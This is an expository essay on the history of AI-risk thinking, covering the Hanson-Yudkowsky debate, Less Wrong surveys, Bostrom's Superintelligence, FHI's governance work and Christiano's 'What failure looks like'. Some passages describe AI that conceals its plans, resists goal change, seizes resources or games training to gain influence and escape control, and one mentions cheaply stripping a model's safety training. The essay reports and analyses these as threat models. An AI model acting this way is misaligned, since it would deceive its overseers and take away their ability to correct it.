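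He was a 63-year-old engineer writing from Bostrom's own institute at Oxford, so doubts about a lone superintelligence were evidently not limited to economists or outsiders. The main objection to his picture is that customers may prefer one agent that can do a whole job to a set of narrow services they have to combine themselves. By 2026 the market had partly gone that way, with the leading companies selling general models that work as agents, alone or in large teams. This fits Yudkowsky's claim that an AI able to do one demanding human job could learn many others, just as an economy able to make toasters can also make other things. Yet the companies rent out millions of copies of these models as services, and no single copy controls the rest.

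### The dispute on the evidence of 2025 and 2026

The evidence so far favours Hanson on concentration. None of the leading companies has pulled far ahead of the others. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which anyone could download and which did about as well in mathematics and programming. The best freely available models are still only months behind the leaders. One would expect this if methods leak and rivals copy them.

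Outsiders cannot tell exactly how close the race is, because companies use and test new models internally before releasing them. Yudkowsky also expected one project to pull away only after AI could do AI research for itself, so a close race before that point is compatible with his view.

Hanson's view of content also held up better. He had argued that AI developers would need to "inherit big chunks of the vast human content heritage", and today's language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing. Most of them also share one basic design, as his argument about standards would suggest. But the models learned this content for themselves, and Yudkowsky was right to dismiss Cyc's hand-entered facts as a dead end. He was also right that AI would arrive before brain emulation, but he did not foresee how, since he had expected to need a deep theory of intelligence and wanted nothing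 to do with neural networks. He has since written that deep learning became general faster and earlier than the view he defended against Hanson had implied.

It is harder to tell which of them the evidence on speed favours. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures how long a skilled person would need for the tasks, mostly in software, that a model completes half the time. METR's study *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) put this length at a little under an hour for the best model of early 2025. It had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and the pace may have picked up in 2024. The length has kept growing rapidly since the study. In the model above, doubling times shrink when *p* is greater than 1, so a lasting acceleration would favour Yudkowsky. However, a few fast years are a short record, and any acceleration may not come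 from AI improving itself, because companies have also been spending far more on chips and staff.

There has also been no sudden leap of the kind Yudkowsky described. He wrote in 2008 that it would count against him to some degree if programmers pushed an AI smoothly up to average human ability. He did not expect a smooth rise to continue past the level of a very smart human without an intelligence explosion. AI is now proving theorems that defeated mathematicians for decades, and people are still directing its development. This is some evidence against his prediction, though AI's abilities are so uneven that it may not have passed that level overall. Hanson's forecast hasn't come true either, since the world economy is nowhere near doubling every month.

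The feedback itself is now real, with AI doing a rising share of the research, especially the programming, at the companies that build it. *AlphaEvolve* (Google DeepMind, 2025) describes a system built on the company's Gemini models that found a way to speed up one of the calculations used in training Gemini by 23%. This shortened the whole training by 1%.

Both men could claim this trend as support, as some rough arithmetic shows. If AI instantly did half of the work in a research project and people did the rest at their usual pace, the project would run only twice as fast. Hanson had this kind of muting effect in mind, where the slowest parts of a process hold back the others. But if AI did 90% of the work, the project would run ten times as fast, and at 99%, a hundred times. Yudkowsky had made this point about automated factories in 2008, when he argued that automating one step among many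 is only a marginal improvement because the system cannot run at full speed until the last human has left it.

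## Less Wrong readers in their own surveys, 2009 to today

The 166 readers who mostly sided with Yudkowsky against Hanson were answering the first in a long series of Less Wrong surveys. No other early AI risk community has left such a detailed record of who its members were and what they believed. The blogger Scott Alexander ran the surveys up to 2014 and published most of the raw answers, so other readers could check his analysis or do their own.

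| Year | Replies | Male | White | Median age | Libertarian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 166 | 96% | 94% | 25 | 45% |
| 2011 | 1,090 | 89% | 86% | 25 | 32% |
| 2012 | 1,195 | 89% | 85% | 26 | 30% |
| 2013 | 1,636 | 89% | 84% | 25 | 27% |
| 2014 | 1,503 | 87% | 86% | 26 | 25% |
| 2023 | 558 | 89% | 79% | 29 | – |

The libertarian share for 2009 covers only the 138 people who gave a readable answer about politics, and the 2023 figure for men counts people assigned male at birth. Occupations were also lopsided. *2011 Survey Results* reports that about a third of respondents were computer scientists and another 16% worked in the hard sciences, while 5.8% were social scientists and 3.6% philosophers. Students made up 43% of respondents.

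When the 2009 results came out, one reader worried that this mix might make the group less rational, because engineers and computer scientists seemed to him unusually prone to junk science. Another suggested this was because they spend their days with designed systems, where a little evidence is often enough to work out the master plan. Someone used to such systems might well expect that intelligence also has a master plan and that a program could find it.

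The readership stayed young because new readers kept replacing old ones. The average age was 27 in 2009 and 30.5 in 2023, whereas a fixed group would have aged 14 years. More than half of the respondents in 2012 had not taken the survey the year before. Later surveys are harder to compare with the early ones because the number of replies varied widely. *2022 Survey Results* lists 3,083 for 2016, when the organisers also sought out readers who had moved to related sites, then about 300 in 2017, 61 in 2020 and 186 in 2022.

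Nearly half of the 2022 respondents had also taken the survey of Astral Codex Ten, Alexander's later blog. *The general social survey and the acx survey* reports that the blog's readers had an average age of 37.6 in 2025, compared with 50 for American adults. People around the site are still younger on average than the public, but many are no longer students.

### What they expected to kill most people

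From 2011 the surveys asked which disaster was most likely to wipe out more than 90% of humanity before 2100. The options included "unfriendly AI", Yudkowsky's term for an AI whose aims conflict with human interests. He had founded the site partly to interest people in this danger, so one might expect it to have come first.

| Disaster chosen | 2011 | 2012 | 2013 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered pandemic | 17.8% | 23.0% | 22.8% | 20.6% |
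| Unfriendly AI | 16.5% | 13.5% | 14.2% | 16.2% |
| Nuclear war | 13.9% | 13.1% | 12.8% | 15.8% |
| Environmental collapse | 13.3% | 14.5% | 15.3% | 14.5% |
| Economic or political collapse | 12.3% | 11.6% | 10.7% | 10.0% |
| Natural pandemic | 8.2% | 8.4% | 8.8% | 7.5% |

Engineered pandemics ranked first every time, and in 2012 and 2013 environmental collapse also ranked above AI. Asteroids and nanotechnology got about 4% each. One reader noted that 38.5% of respondents had read at least three quarters of the Sequences, Yudkowsky's long series of essays on reasoning, but only 16.5% chose AI, and asked whether the Singularity Institute had explained itself badly. Another pointed out that if 83.5% had chosen AI, people would have taken that as proof of groupthink.

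The wording of the question explains some of the gap. Respondents had to choose the most likely catastrophe, and a person could think unfriendly AI half as likely as nuclear war but a thousand times worse, because a war might leave survivors who could rebuild. The question also set a deadline. In 2011, the median guess for the date of the Singularity was 2080, and a quarter of those who guessed put it in 2150 or later. Someone who expected superhuman AI in 2150 could be very worried about it and still choose a pandemic.

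The 16.5% figure was probably very high for 2011, when few people outside such circles had considered the question. The surveys had no comparison group, so they cannot show how much higher it was than elsewhere.

The answers are some evidence against the idea that young men in computing overlook slow or systemic disasters. In 2011, environmental collapse and economic or political collapse together got 25.6% of the answers, well ahead of AI. However, the list offered only one kind of AI disaster, unfriendly AI. A reader who expected banks and ministries to cause a disaster by mismanaging AI had to choose between that option, which described a different mechanism, and economic or political collapse, which left out AI. The results therefore don't show how many people held this view. The omission was probably not deliberate, but it suggests how a founder's vocabulary can limit what a community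 learns about itself.

The readers' fears also differed from what the community spent its time on. After the 2014 survey, one reader complained that pandemics had been the top fear for the third year running and that, as far as he knew, the community had done almost nothing about them. Less Wrong got its reputation from the small minority of readers who wrote for it. In the 2012 survey, only 8.6% of respondents had ever published a post in the main part of the site, and 46% had never posted or commented anywhere on it.

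### Programmers, older readers and women

In the 2012 survey, respondents in computing fields were only slightly more likely than respondents overall to choose unfriendly AI as the biggest problem. A reader checked the data after someone argued that computer scientists were the most likely to hold that view. Among respondents in practical computing, academic computer science and AI, 14.4% chose unfriendly AI, compared with 13.5% of all respondents. They chose engineered pandemics about as often as everyone else did, at 23.7%.

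People in these occupations were 38% of respondents, so about 12.9% of the others must have chosen AI. If every programmer had left and people who answered like the rest had taken their places, the share choosing AI would have fallen by

0.38 × (14.4 − 12.9) ≈ 0.6 points.

This is a negligible composition effect. Within this readership, fear of AI extended beyond people who worked with computers. Training may still have mattered, since the accountants and lawyers on Less Wrong had chosen to read a site full of programmers' arguments and may have thought like programmers to begin with.

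The 2014 survey asked people to rate their agreement with the institute's mission from 1 to 5, and the average was 3.9. Older readers agreed slightly less, with a correlation of −0.15 across 1,404 people, so age was associated with about 2% of the variation in answers. But in 2011, 95% of respondents were under 45 and only eleven were over 60, so the surveys provide little evidence about what a community of sixty-year-olds would have feared.

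Nobody seems to have published the AI answer broken down by gender, although anyone could have done so from the raw data. Indirect evidence suggests that women were more sceptical of some of the site's favourite ideas. In 2011 men on average put the chance that someone then alive would reach the age of 1,000 at 24.7%, and women at 9.2%. The 2012 averages were similar, at 24.3% and 10.5%. Women were also more doubtful in 2011 about cryonics, the freezing of bodies in the hope of later revival.

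Readers who gave higher odds of extreme life extension also tended to agree more with the institute's mission, with a correlation of 0.29 in 2014. Women gave lower odds than men, by about half a standard deviation on average. If this scepticism were the only difference between them, women would have rated the mission about 0.15 points lower on the five-point scale (0.48 × 0.29 × 1.06), a very small gap. This estimate is rough because it combines different years and assumes the same relationship held for both sexes.

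Breaking down the AI answer itself by gender would not have settled much in 2011 either, because only 92 women replied. If they had chosen AI as often as everyone else, about 15 would have picked it, and chance could easily have moved that share by eight percentage points in either direction. At the extreme, if no women had chosen it, 18.5% of the men would have, and a readership of half men and half women would have averaged about 9%. The published totals are therefore consistent with anything from no gender effect to one large enough to cut the share roughly in half. Later surveys had more women, including 179 in 2014, and pooling several years would give a better answer.

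Self-selection limits all of these comparisons, since everyone in them had chosen to read Less Wrong and then to answer a long questionnaire.

### What committed members had in common

Commitment to the site predicted fear of AI better than anything in the published breakdowns by occupation. In the comments on *2011 Survey Results*, a reader measured commitment by combining how much of the Sequences people had read, how long they had been around, and their karma (the points that others award for posts and comments). He then compared this measure with the other answers of 822 respondents. More committed respondents were more likely to name unfriendly AI as the most probable catastrophe. They also expected an earlier Singularity and thought a catastrophe of some kind was more likely.

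Commitment was unrelated to age or gender, so neither explains why the committed members feared AI more, though the finding on gender is weaker because the sample included only about 70 women. Committed members were more often libertarian, almost entirely because the longest-standing readers were, but the result for AI held when length of membership was left out of the measure.

He made about two dozen comparisons and counted a result only if it had less than a 1% chance of arising by luck. The chance of even one false result among them would be about one in four, so the link with AI is probably real. He did not say how large the link was.

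As in 2009, the link could come from socialisation or self-selection, and a survey taken at a single moment cannot distinguish the two. Answers about the many-worlds interpretation of quantum physics, which Yudkowsky defended at length in the Sequences, offer a clue. The interpretation has no bearing on whether AI is dangerous, yet committed readers gave it higher odds in 2011, and in 2014 belief in it correlated with support for the institute's mission at 0.26, a stronger link than the one with age. Knowing the physics made little difference. In 2012, respondents who could solve the Schrödinger equation, the basic equation of quantum mechanics, gave many worlds an average probability of 54.3%, compared with 51.3% among those who could not, a gap small enough to be chance. The two beliefs would be unlikely to go together so consistently unless many readers had got both from Yudkowsky, or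 at least shared a taste for his kind of argument.

This kind of founder effect would also explain why opinions changed so little as the readers changed. Between 2009 and 2011 the number of replies grew more than sixfold and the proportion of women nearly tripled, but Alexander found that most average beliefs had moved by no more than a point or two. From 2011 to 2014 the libertarian share fell from 32% to 25%, while the share choosing unfriendly AI barely changed, from 16.5% to 16.2%. The essays stayed the same throughout, and many newcomers had arrived through Yudkowsky's writing. In 2011, 18% had found the site through his Harry Potter story and 28% had followed it from Overcoming Bias, where he and Hanson had argued.

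Yudkowsky was enthusiastic about cryonics, and committed readers were more likely than newcomers to have signed up for it. But they also thought it less likely to work, which is hard to explain if members simply absorbed whatever the founder recommended. The writer Gwern examined the same pattern in the 2012 survey in *LessWrong and cryonics*. A sixth of the veterans had signed up and none of the newcomers had, yet the veterans gave cryonics lower odds of working.

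Older members may have had more money. They may also, as one reader suggested in 2011, have become more willing to accept a small chance of success when the reward was large enough. If so, members learned a way of making decisions from the site as well as a set of beliefs. Someone who pays for a small chance of revival may also think AI is worth working on even if they consider a pandemic more likely, which would fit the survey results fairly well.

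### Karnofsky's challenge

In May 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, explained in a long Less Wrong post, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute*, why he would not recommend donating to the institute. Karnofsky had studied social science at Harvard and then worked at a hedge fund. His post gave the site's readers a good reason to doubt the institute.

Karnofsky argued that an AI built to pursue a supposedly safe goal would be extremely dangerous even if its makers had a theory showing that the goal was safe, because the theory might contain an unnoticed error. He thought the institute had overlooked a safer design, which he called tool AI. Google Maps, for example, works out the best route and displays it, but doesn't drive the car. A far more capable program could likewise present its plans and leave people to decide.

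He also thought the institute's scenario required many separate things to be true. For example, five independent steps that are each 70% likely have only a 17% chance of all happening. The rest of his criticism was about the organisation itself. He thought it had few impressive outside endorsements, rarely exposed its ideas to tests it might fail, and overestimated its own rationality.

Yudkowsky replied in June that a tool would not avoid the problem. He argued that a program that searches for good plans must already contain some standard of what counts as good, and that people could not safely check a plan too complicated for them to follow. The institute's director, Luke Muehlhauser, responded to the rest of the criticism in July. He accepted many of the complaints about how the institute had been run and described what it was doing about them.

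Readers voted Karnofsky's post one of the highest-rated in the site's history, which suggests they did not merely defer to its founder. Six months later, the share of respondents choosing unfriendly AI was three points lower. That drop was only just larger than chance would produce, and the share had recovered by 2014, so it is weak evidence that the post changed readers' views.

His background was in social science and finance, and like Hanson he found the institute's scenario less convincing than its author did. But he proposed a safer program as the alternative to a dangerous agent, and his main objections were still about what one very capable machine would do. He did not suggest that the danger lay in markets or governments. The founder effect may be strongest in the choice of question, since even a critic who rejects the founder's answer takes up the same question.

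By 2016 Karnofsky had publicly changed his mind and was treating AI risk as a priority at the foundation he then ran, since renamed Coefficient Giving. He had spent years talking to people in the field, and machine learning had advanced quickly, so both social influence and new evidence could have persuaded him.

### How the discussion changed after ChatGPT

The release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 gave all the site's users new evidence at the same time. Researchers compared posts from the year before the release with posts from the year after, using 884 that carried the site's labels for AI risk or alignment. They first read a small number closely and found two ways of talking about danger. What they called abstract risk came from a future AI acting on its own, as in the paperclip scenario. Tangible risk mostly meant people misusing existing systems, for example to write malicious software.

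They wrote 32 model sentences for each kind and had a computer measure how closely every post resembled them. To check the method, three people sorted 40 of the posts by hand and settled their disagreements by discussion. The program matched their final verdict 85% of the time, while any two of the people had agreed about 80% of the time.

The share of posts that leaned towards tangible risk rose from 28.5% before ChatGPT to 39.5% afterwards. A stricter analysis, which excluded posts the program had classified with low confidence, found a moderate shift in the same direction. A smaller shift followed the release of GPT-4 the following March. Most authors wrote about both kinds of risk, so the site had not divided into two camps.

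Readers in the 2023 survey were still 89% male, and 56.5% worked in computing, an even higher share than before. Much the same kind of people had begun to write about different dangers within a year, and the obvious cause was ChatGPT, which anyone could try. However, the study did not follow individual authors over time, so some of the change could have come from new contributors whom ChatGPT had attracted.

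About 60% of the posts still leaned towards abstract risk after the release. The researchers equated tangible risk with Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis, but the two match only loosely. One of their main examples was a demonstration that anyone with less than $200 could strip the safety training from a freely available language model. A criminal who uses such a model is at fault in a way that nobody is in a systemic failure. The danger also begins when the model is released, without banks or ministries first having to weaken gradually.

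## Philosophers and political scientists at Oxford

Bostrom took the subject from the mailing lists into a university. In 2005 he founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford with a small part of a gift from James Martin, an IT entrepreneur who had given the university more than £70 million. The institute belonged to the Faculty of Philosophy, but political scientists joined it later, so people from different disciplines worked on AI in the same building and shared many contacts. It closed in 2024.

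### Who worked there

Bostrom had studied philosophy, mathematics, logic, AI, physics and computational neuroscience. For the first few years he had only about three salaried researchers. *Timeline of Future of Humanity Institute* lists four research fellows who arrived in 2006. Anders Sandberg, from the Extropians mailing list, had a doctorate in computational neuroscience. Rebecca Roache was a philosopher who had worked in IT, Nicholas Shackel was a philosopher who studied rationality, and Rafaela Hillerbrand had trained in both physics and philosophy.

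Two of the institute's first four fellows, Roache and Hillerbrand, were women, a much higher share than in any Less Wrong survey. But neither worked mainly on AI. Roache studied the ethics of human enhancement, then the institute's main subject, and Hillerbrand studied how to assess catastrophic risks. When AI became a priority, Bostrom hired two men, Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey, in 2011 and 2012 to work on its technical safety. The best-known senior researchers were also men: Bostrom and Sandberg from Sweden, the Australian Toby Ord, who had moved from computer science to philosophy, and the American engineer Eric Drexler. Ough (2025), in *The Misfit Prodigy*, counts Drexler among the Extropians as well. Hanson was a research associate, and Yudkowsky spoke at the institute's 2008 conference on global catastrophes.

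Nobody seems to have published a breakdown of the Future of Humanity Institute's whole staff by gender or discipline. Its *Annual Review 2016* puts the total at about 24 and names seven people hired that year, including two women, one of them an administrator. Two photographs in Sandberg's *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024) suggest that the gender balance differed between teams. Five of the nine people pictured at the launch of the AI governance programme in 2017 were women, compared with one of the six at an AI safety discussion a few months later. Photographs are a poor sample, however, and some of the people at the launch were support staff.

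The university's rules also affected who could join. Sandberg writes that the institute could hardly ever appoint a senior person whose discipline belonged to another faculty. It also had to favour people with conventional academic careers, which sometimes kept it from hiring members of under-represented groups. Most contracts lasted two or three years, and perhaps 30% of those hired received an extension. Sandberg thought this kept the people who loved the institute's kind of work. It would also have made it harder for a newcomer with a different approach to stay.

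The mix of disciplines at the Future of Humanity Institute widened over time. A job notice from December 2015 asked for research in philosophy, mathematics or economics. By 2020 the governance team was advertising for people from many disciplines, including international relations. The institute had about 40 staff at its peak, and Ough reports in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* that far more of them came from outside philosophy than from within. The governance team became the institute's largest, then left the university in 2021 to escape its bureaucracy. The faculty had already frozen the institute's hiring and fundraising, and it let the remaining contracts lapse.

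### The argument of *Superintelligence*

In 2009 Bostrom began a book on existential risk in general, but the chapter on AI kept growing until it became *Superintelligence* (2014). Effective altruist money cannot easily explain this shift to AI, because the large grants from the foundation now called Coefficient Giving came later, in 2017 and 2018. Between 2005 and 2016 the institute got about 60% of its funding from Martin's school at Oxford, 20% from an insurance company and 20% from private donors.

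The argument starts with the speed of takeoff. Bostrom wrote it as

rate of improvement = optimisation power / recalcitrance.

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving a system. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. At first, people supply nearly all the effort. After a point Bostrom called the crossover, the AI supplies most of it, so each gain in its ability also increases the effort.

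What happens next depends on recalcitrance. Suppose an AI does all the research on itself, so that the effort equals its ability, which starts at 1. If recalcitrance stays constant, growth is exponential, as with *p* = 1 in the simple model of the Hanson-Yudkowsky debate. If recalcitrance starts at 10 and doubles each time ability doubles, because the easy improvements run out, the first doubling of ability takes 10 units of time and the second takes 20. If it starts at 10 but halves each time ability doubles, the doublings take 5 units, then 2.5, then 1.25.

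Bostrom gave several reasons to expect low recalcitrance around human level, meaning that an AI there would be easy to improve. Two of them resembled Yudkowsky's: there might be spare hardware, and a single missing insight might be holding AI back. Another was that an AI that had just learned to read well could absorb whole libraries. He also thought that people exaggerate the gap between a dull person and a brilliant one, which is small compared with the gap between a mouse and either, so an AI might pass through the human range quickly. He considered a takeoff lasting decades unlikely and an explosive one more probable.

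The equation is close to a definition, because researchers can't measure recalcitrance directly and have to infer it from how much improvement a given effort produces. The predictions come from Bostrom's separate claims about hardware, reading and insight, and the claim about reading has held up poorly. Language models were trained on much of the internet before they could do a day's skilled work, so they used up most of the reserve of unread text gradually and early.

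Next, Bostrom compared the length of the takeoff with the gap between competitors. In past technology races, the runner-up was usually a few months to a few years behind. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb four years after the United States. If the leading project is six months ahead and its takeoff lasts a week, it will finish long before anyone else starts. If the takeoff lasts ten years, several projects will be going through it at the same time.

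A project that finishes alone might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology and other resources large enough to take complete control of the world. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for four years and did not try to take such control. Bostrom thought an AI might show less restraint, since it would not have to worry about disloyal subordinates and might always want more. A project that took control would create a singleton, his term from a 2006 paper for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. A democratic world government would also be a singleton, and a coalition of states that kept control of its AI could be one too.

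The last steps concern the goals of a machine in this position. According to the orthogonality thesis, almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a brilliant machine could care only about paperclips. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, most final goals give an agent reason to keep existing, protect its goal from change and acquire resources. The paperclip machine therefore hides its plans until nobody can stop it. Bostrom concluded that catastrophe was a likely default outcome unless someone found a way to control the AI or give it good goals beforehand.

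### Worlds with many AIs

Bostrom gave a full chapter of *Superintelligence* to multipolar outcomes, in which no single agent takes over, though critics often treat the book as if it were only about that kind of takeover. He compared human workers with horses. The United States had about 26 million horses in 1915 and about 2 million by the early 1950s, because tractors and cars did the same work for less. If a company could copy a digital worker for the price of running it, wages would fall towards that price, which might be too little for a human to live on.

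People who owned shares or land could become very rich in this economy, while others would depend on charity or the state. Competition might also change the digital workers by favouring those that worked without rest and enjoyed nothing. In the extreme case Bostrom described, civilisation would keep growing but contain no consciousness, which would be a systemic failure. He added that a multipolar world might not stay multipolar, because a later breakthrough or a treaty could still produce a singleton.

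He considered systemic failure, but only in a world where machines had already matched or surpassed people. He wrote little about mediocre AI in banks and ministries. Several other chapters were about how to control a single superintelligence or choose its values, and readers remembered those.

### What philosophy contributed

Analytic philosophers often test an idea by taking it to an extreme and removing anything that might distract from it. This method suits the orthogonality thesis, because imagining a mind with unlimited intelligence and a ridiculous goal helps test whether intelligence guarantees goodwill. Yudkowsky had once assumed that intelligence does guarantee goodwill, and a clear counterexample is a good way to correct that mistake.

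The drawback is that the imagined agent has one fixed goal and hardly any surroundings, whereas real companies have lawyers, customers, rival departments and a budget. Governments appear in *Superintelligence* as sponsors of a project or as powers that might seize one, but Bostrom mostly treated each government as a single actor with a plan. He said little about how an inspector might miss a fault because her agency had lost half its staff. The thesis also concerns only which minds are possible, not which ones companies are likely to build.

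Philosophers at the institute were able to see systemic failure, since the institute had a paid project on it. Insurers use computer models to price hurricane and earthquake risk, and many companies use the same few. If one of those models is wrong, all its users make the same mistake, and a single disaster could ruin them together. Banks that all relied on one AI model would face much the same problem. Between 2013 and 2016 the insurer Amlin paid the institute £0.9 million to study the danger to insurers, and the team produced a scoring system for it. Sandberg recalls that the work "was not a natural fit", and it later passed to another Oxford group.

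The institute's mathematicians and philosophers also wrote about competition early on. In *Racing to the Precipice*, first circulated in 2013, Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled a race to build the first advanced AI, in which each team could move faster by taking less care. They found that the danger grew when teams knew more about one another's progress, since a team that knows a rival is close has more reason to neglect safety. No team in the model is malicious, and all would be safer if they slowed down together.

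### Accidents, misuse and structure

The institute announced in its 2016 review that it was recruiting a leading international relations specialist from a top American university. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist at Yale, joined in 2017 to start the governance programme. He had studied the causes of war and why leaders fight over reputation and honour.

Two years later Dafoe and Remco Zwetsloot, a doctoral student in political science at Yale, set out what they called a structural perspective on risk in *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe 2019). They observed that people usually sorted the dangers into accidents, where a system does something unintended, and misuse, where a person uses it unethically. Both categories focus on the last step before the harm and suggest changing one engineer's behaviour or stopping one criminal. They were interested in cases where changing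 any single person's behaviour would make little difference. They wrote that with an avalanche, it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set it off.

Their historical example was the European railways before the First World War. According to one disputed interpretation, tightly interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which helped turn a crisis into a general war. The trains worked as designed and nobody misused them. AI might affect nuclear deterrence in a similar way. If it helped one state track another's missiles and submarines, the second state might fear losing them and strike first in a crisis, even if no AI took part in the fighting.

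Competition can also influence AI. In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian, and commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators found the car had detected her early enough to brake. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared frequent stops would make the car look worse than its competitors, and they were under pressure to impress a new chief executive who might close their unit. Hiring better programmers might have helped, but regulation and legal liability would have changed the incentives.

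Zwetsloot and Dafoe also concluded that social scientists and historians should join the discussion, since many of them spend their careers studying wars, segregation and other outcomes that may occur without anyone intending them.

The contrast between Dafoe and Bostrom is some of the best available evidence that discipline affects threat models. Dafoe emphasised a different kind of cause and supported his case with examples of wars and regulators, whereas Bostrom had used imagined agents. Both were men from elite universities, and Dafoe worked in Bostrom's institute and shared many of his contacts, so gender and location cannot explain these differences.

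However, this comparison is far from a controlled experiment. The institute recruited a specialist in international politics because it already wanted to study the subject. By 2017, companies were also competing to build advanced AI, which made races easier to notice. Dafoe had not abandoned the older fear either. In 2016, he and the computer scientist Stuart Russell had published the article "Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence".

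Colleagues may also have influenced one another. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom described inventions that would devastate civilisation because of the incentives they gave states or millions of individuals. This is close to a structural argument, though he had written about races before Dafoe came. His proposed remedies, much stronger global governance and preventive policing, would bring the world nearer to a singleton. Political scientists probably added evidence and emphasis to an idea the philosophers already had.

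### Boring apocalypses

In *Governing Boring Apocalypses* (2018), Hin-Yan Liu, Kristian Cedervall Lauta and Matthijs Maas of the University of Copenhagen's law faculty moved further from Bostrom's approach. They borrowed a distinction from the study of natural disasters between hazard, vulnerability and exposure. A hazard is the event itself, such as an earthquake. Vulnerability is how easily it damages a society, and exposure is how much of the society lies in its path. Chile's 2010 earthquake was much stronger than Haiti's that year, but it killed about 500 people while Haiti's killed at least 100,000, largely because Haiti's buildings were weaker and the fault lay close to the capital.

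Liu, Lauta and Maas argued that researchers on existential risk had concentrated on spectacular hazards that could each kill everyone directly. They thought a society might also collapse because several ordinary problems struck when its laws, technology and institutions were already fragile. They called these disasters boring because no single cause would look important enough to attract attention. They warned that working only on the spectacular hazards might leave humanity more vulnerable overall.

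Lauta was an expert on the law of disasters, and his training clearly influenced this focus on vulnerabilities. When a dam fails, lawyers are used to asking who had a duty to maintain it. But the approach is hard to apply in practice because almost any social problem could count as a vulnerability. Researchers with limited money would still have to decide which ones might plausibly contribute to extinction, and poor pensions or a slow court system may never do so. With a discrete hazard, they at least have something specific to estimate.

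### *Democratising Risk* and its critics

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp turned these disagreements into a criticism of the field's membership, arguing in *Democratising Risk* (2021) that a small, unrepresentative group had chosen the field's definitions and methods. Cremer had been a research scholar at FHI, and Kemp, who had trained in international relations, worked at its sister centre in Cambridge. They called the dominant view the "techno-utopian approach" and traced it to three commitments: transhumanism; a form of utilitarianism that favours creating as many happy lives as possible; and longtermism, which puts great weight on people in the distant future.

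Cremer and Kemp's clearest example was the definition of existential risk. Bostrom's definition covered extinction and any permanent failure to reach humanity's technological potential. A peaceful farming society that lasted a million years could therefore count as an existential catastrophe. A transhumanist might accept that, but many people would not. Cremer and Kemp thought researchers should study extinction separately from the question of which future is best.

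Cremer and Kemp also criticised estimating the risk from each hazard separately. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century at about 1 in 10 for AI that does not share human values and 1 in 1,000 for climate change. A method based on direct routes to extinction will tend to rank climate change low, since much of its harm would come through famine, migration and war. They recommended that the field adopt the fuller risk assessment used in disaster studies, become more diverse and open its policy advice to public deliberation.

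Cremer wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that some senior scholars had privately warned them that they could lose funding if they criticised leading figures. This supports their claim about power, but it comes from one side and readers could not check the conversations. Some Forum readers objected that the paper combined ideas that people often hold separately. Ord, for example, had argued that duties to past generations and concern for people alive today also give reasons to prevent extinction. He had also discussed risk factors, such as war between great powers, that make other catastrophes more likely.

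The case for wider participation is stronger for values than for forecasts. Whether a farming society would be a tragedy depends on what people care about, and a few philosophers have no special right to decide that for everyone. A representative assembly would be less help in estimating how quickly recalcitrance rises. More varied experts might still improve the estimate by suggesting causes others had missed, as Okruhlik argued about fertilisation. But Cremer and Kemp did not show that a more diverse field would have feared AI less.

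### Three waves and a slow change of authors

In *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, SJ Beard and Phil Torres (2020) divided the history of existential risk research into three waves. The first was rooted in transhumanism and hopes for technology, and the second grew out of longtermism and effective altruism. The third drew on disaster studies, environmental science, international relations and the social study of technology. In their account, attention to vulnerability and complex systems grew as new disciplines joined the field.

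The waves overlapped considerably. FHI contributed to all three, and Bostrom's chapter on multipolar scenarios fits the earlier waves by date and author, but its subject belongs partly to the third. Beard worked at the Cambridge centre that produced much of the third wave, so the history is partly a participant's account of his own side.

In *The state of global catastrophic risk research* (2025), Florian Jehn, John-Oliver Engler and colleagues, including Kemp, examined 3,437 documents that mentioned existential or global catastrophic risk. They sorted the documents by shared references into ten clusters, which extended well beyond AI to climate change, pandemics, agriculture, economics and psychology. Yet men still greatly outnumbered women among the authors, most of the research came from the United States and Britain, and a small group had written much of it. Some of the breadth of subjects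 comes from the search method, because a climate scientist who used the phrase "existential risk" once would count as part of the field.

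## Alignment researchers and the turn to systemic risks

Alignment researchers do technical work to make AI systems pursue the aims their makers intend. Many of them came to the subject through Less Wrong, and as a group they still resemble its early readers. In a 2024 survey of these researchers, men outnumbered women by almost nine to one, about the same ratio as on Less Wrong in 2011, and most respondents were under 30. But from 2019, some of the field's best-known members described catastrophes that involve no lone superintelligence, in which people gradually lose control of companies, markets and governments that run on AI.

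### Getting what you measure

Paul Christiano was working at OpenAI when he published *What failure looks like* in 2019. He had studied mathematics at MIT and theoretical computer science at Berkeley, and had written about AI risk on Less Wrong since his student days. He began by writing that failure would probably not look like the usual picture of a powerful, malicious AI that takes its makers by surprise.

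The first half of his account concerns trial and error. A campaign that wants Bob to vote for Alice can test many messages and keep the ones that work. It can't use the same method to help Bob decide whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants, because nobody can quickly measure whether the help worked. Machine learning makes the first kind of task much easier and does less for the second. Organisations therefore get better at hitting targets that only stand in for what people care about. The police bring down reported crime, but eventually by hiding their failures and suppressing complaints. Companies increase their profits, eventually by manipulating customers and capturing regulators.

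For a while people notice these problems and improve the targets. Then the system becomes too complicated for anyone to understand, and people have to leave the repairs to trial and error too. Any state that slows down falls behind economically and militarily. Many people are getting richer, so even well-informed observers disagree about whether anything is wrong, and they may never all come to see that something is.

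The second half is closer to the older fear of a misaligned takeover, but it involves many AIs at once and a society that already depends on them. Training keeps whatever behaviour scores well. An AI that wants influence for its own ends has a good reason to score well, because that is how it gets put to use. Its makers may therefore be unable to tell it from an honest one. Many such systems could make themselves useful throughout the economy. If a war, a cyberattack or a natural disaster then caused a few of them to fail, those failures could set off others until people could no longer recover control.

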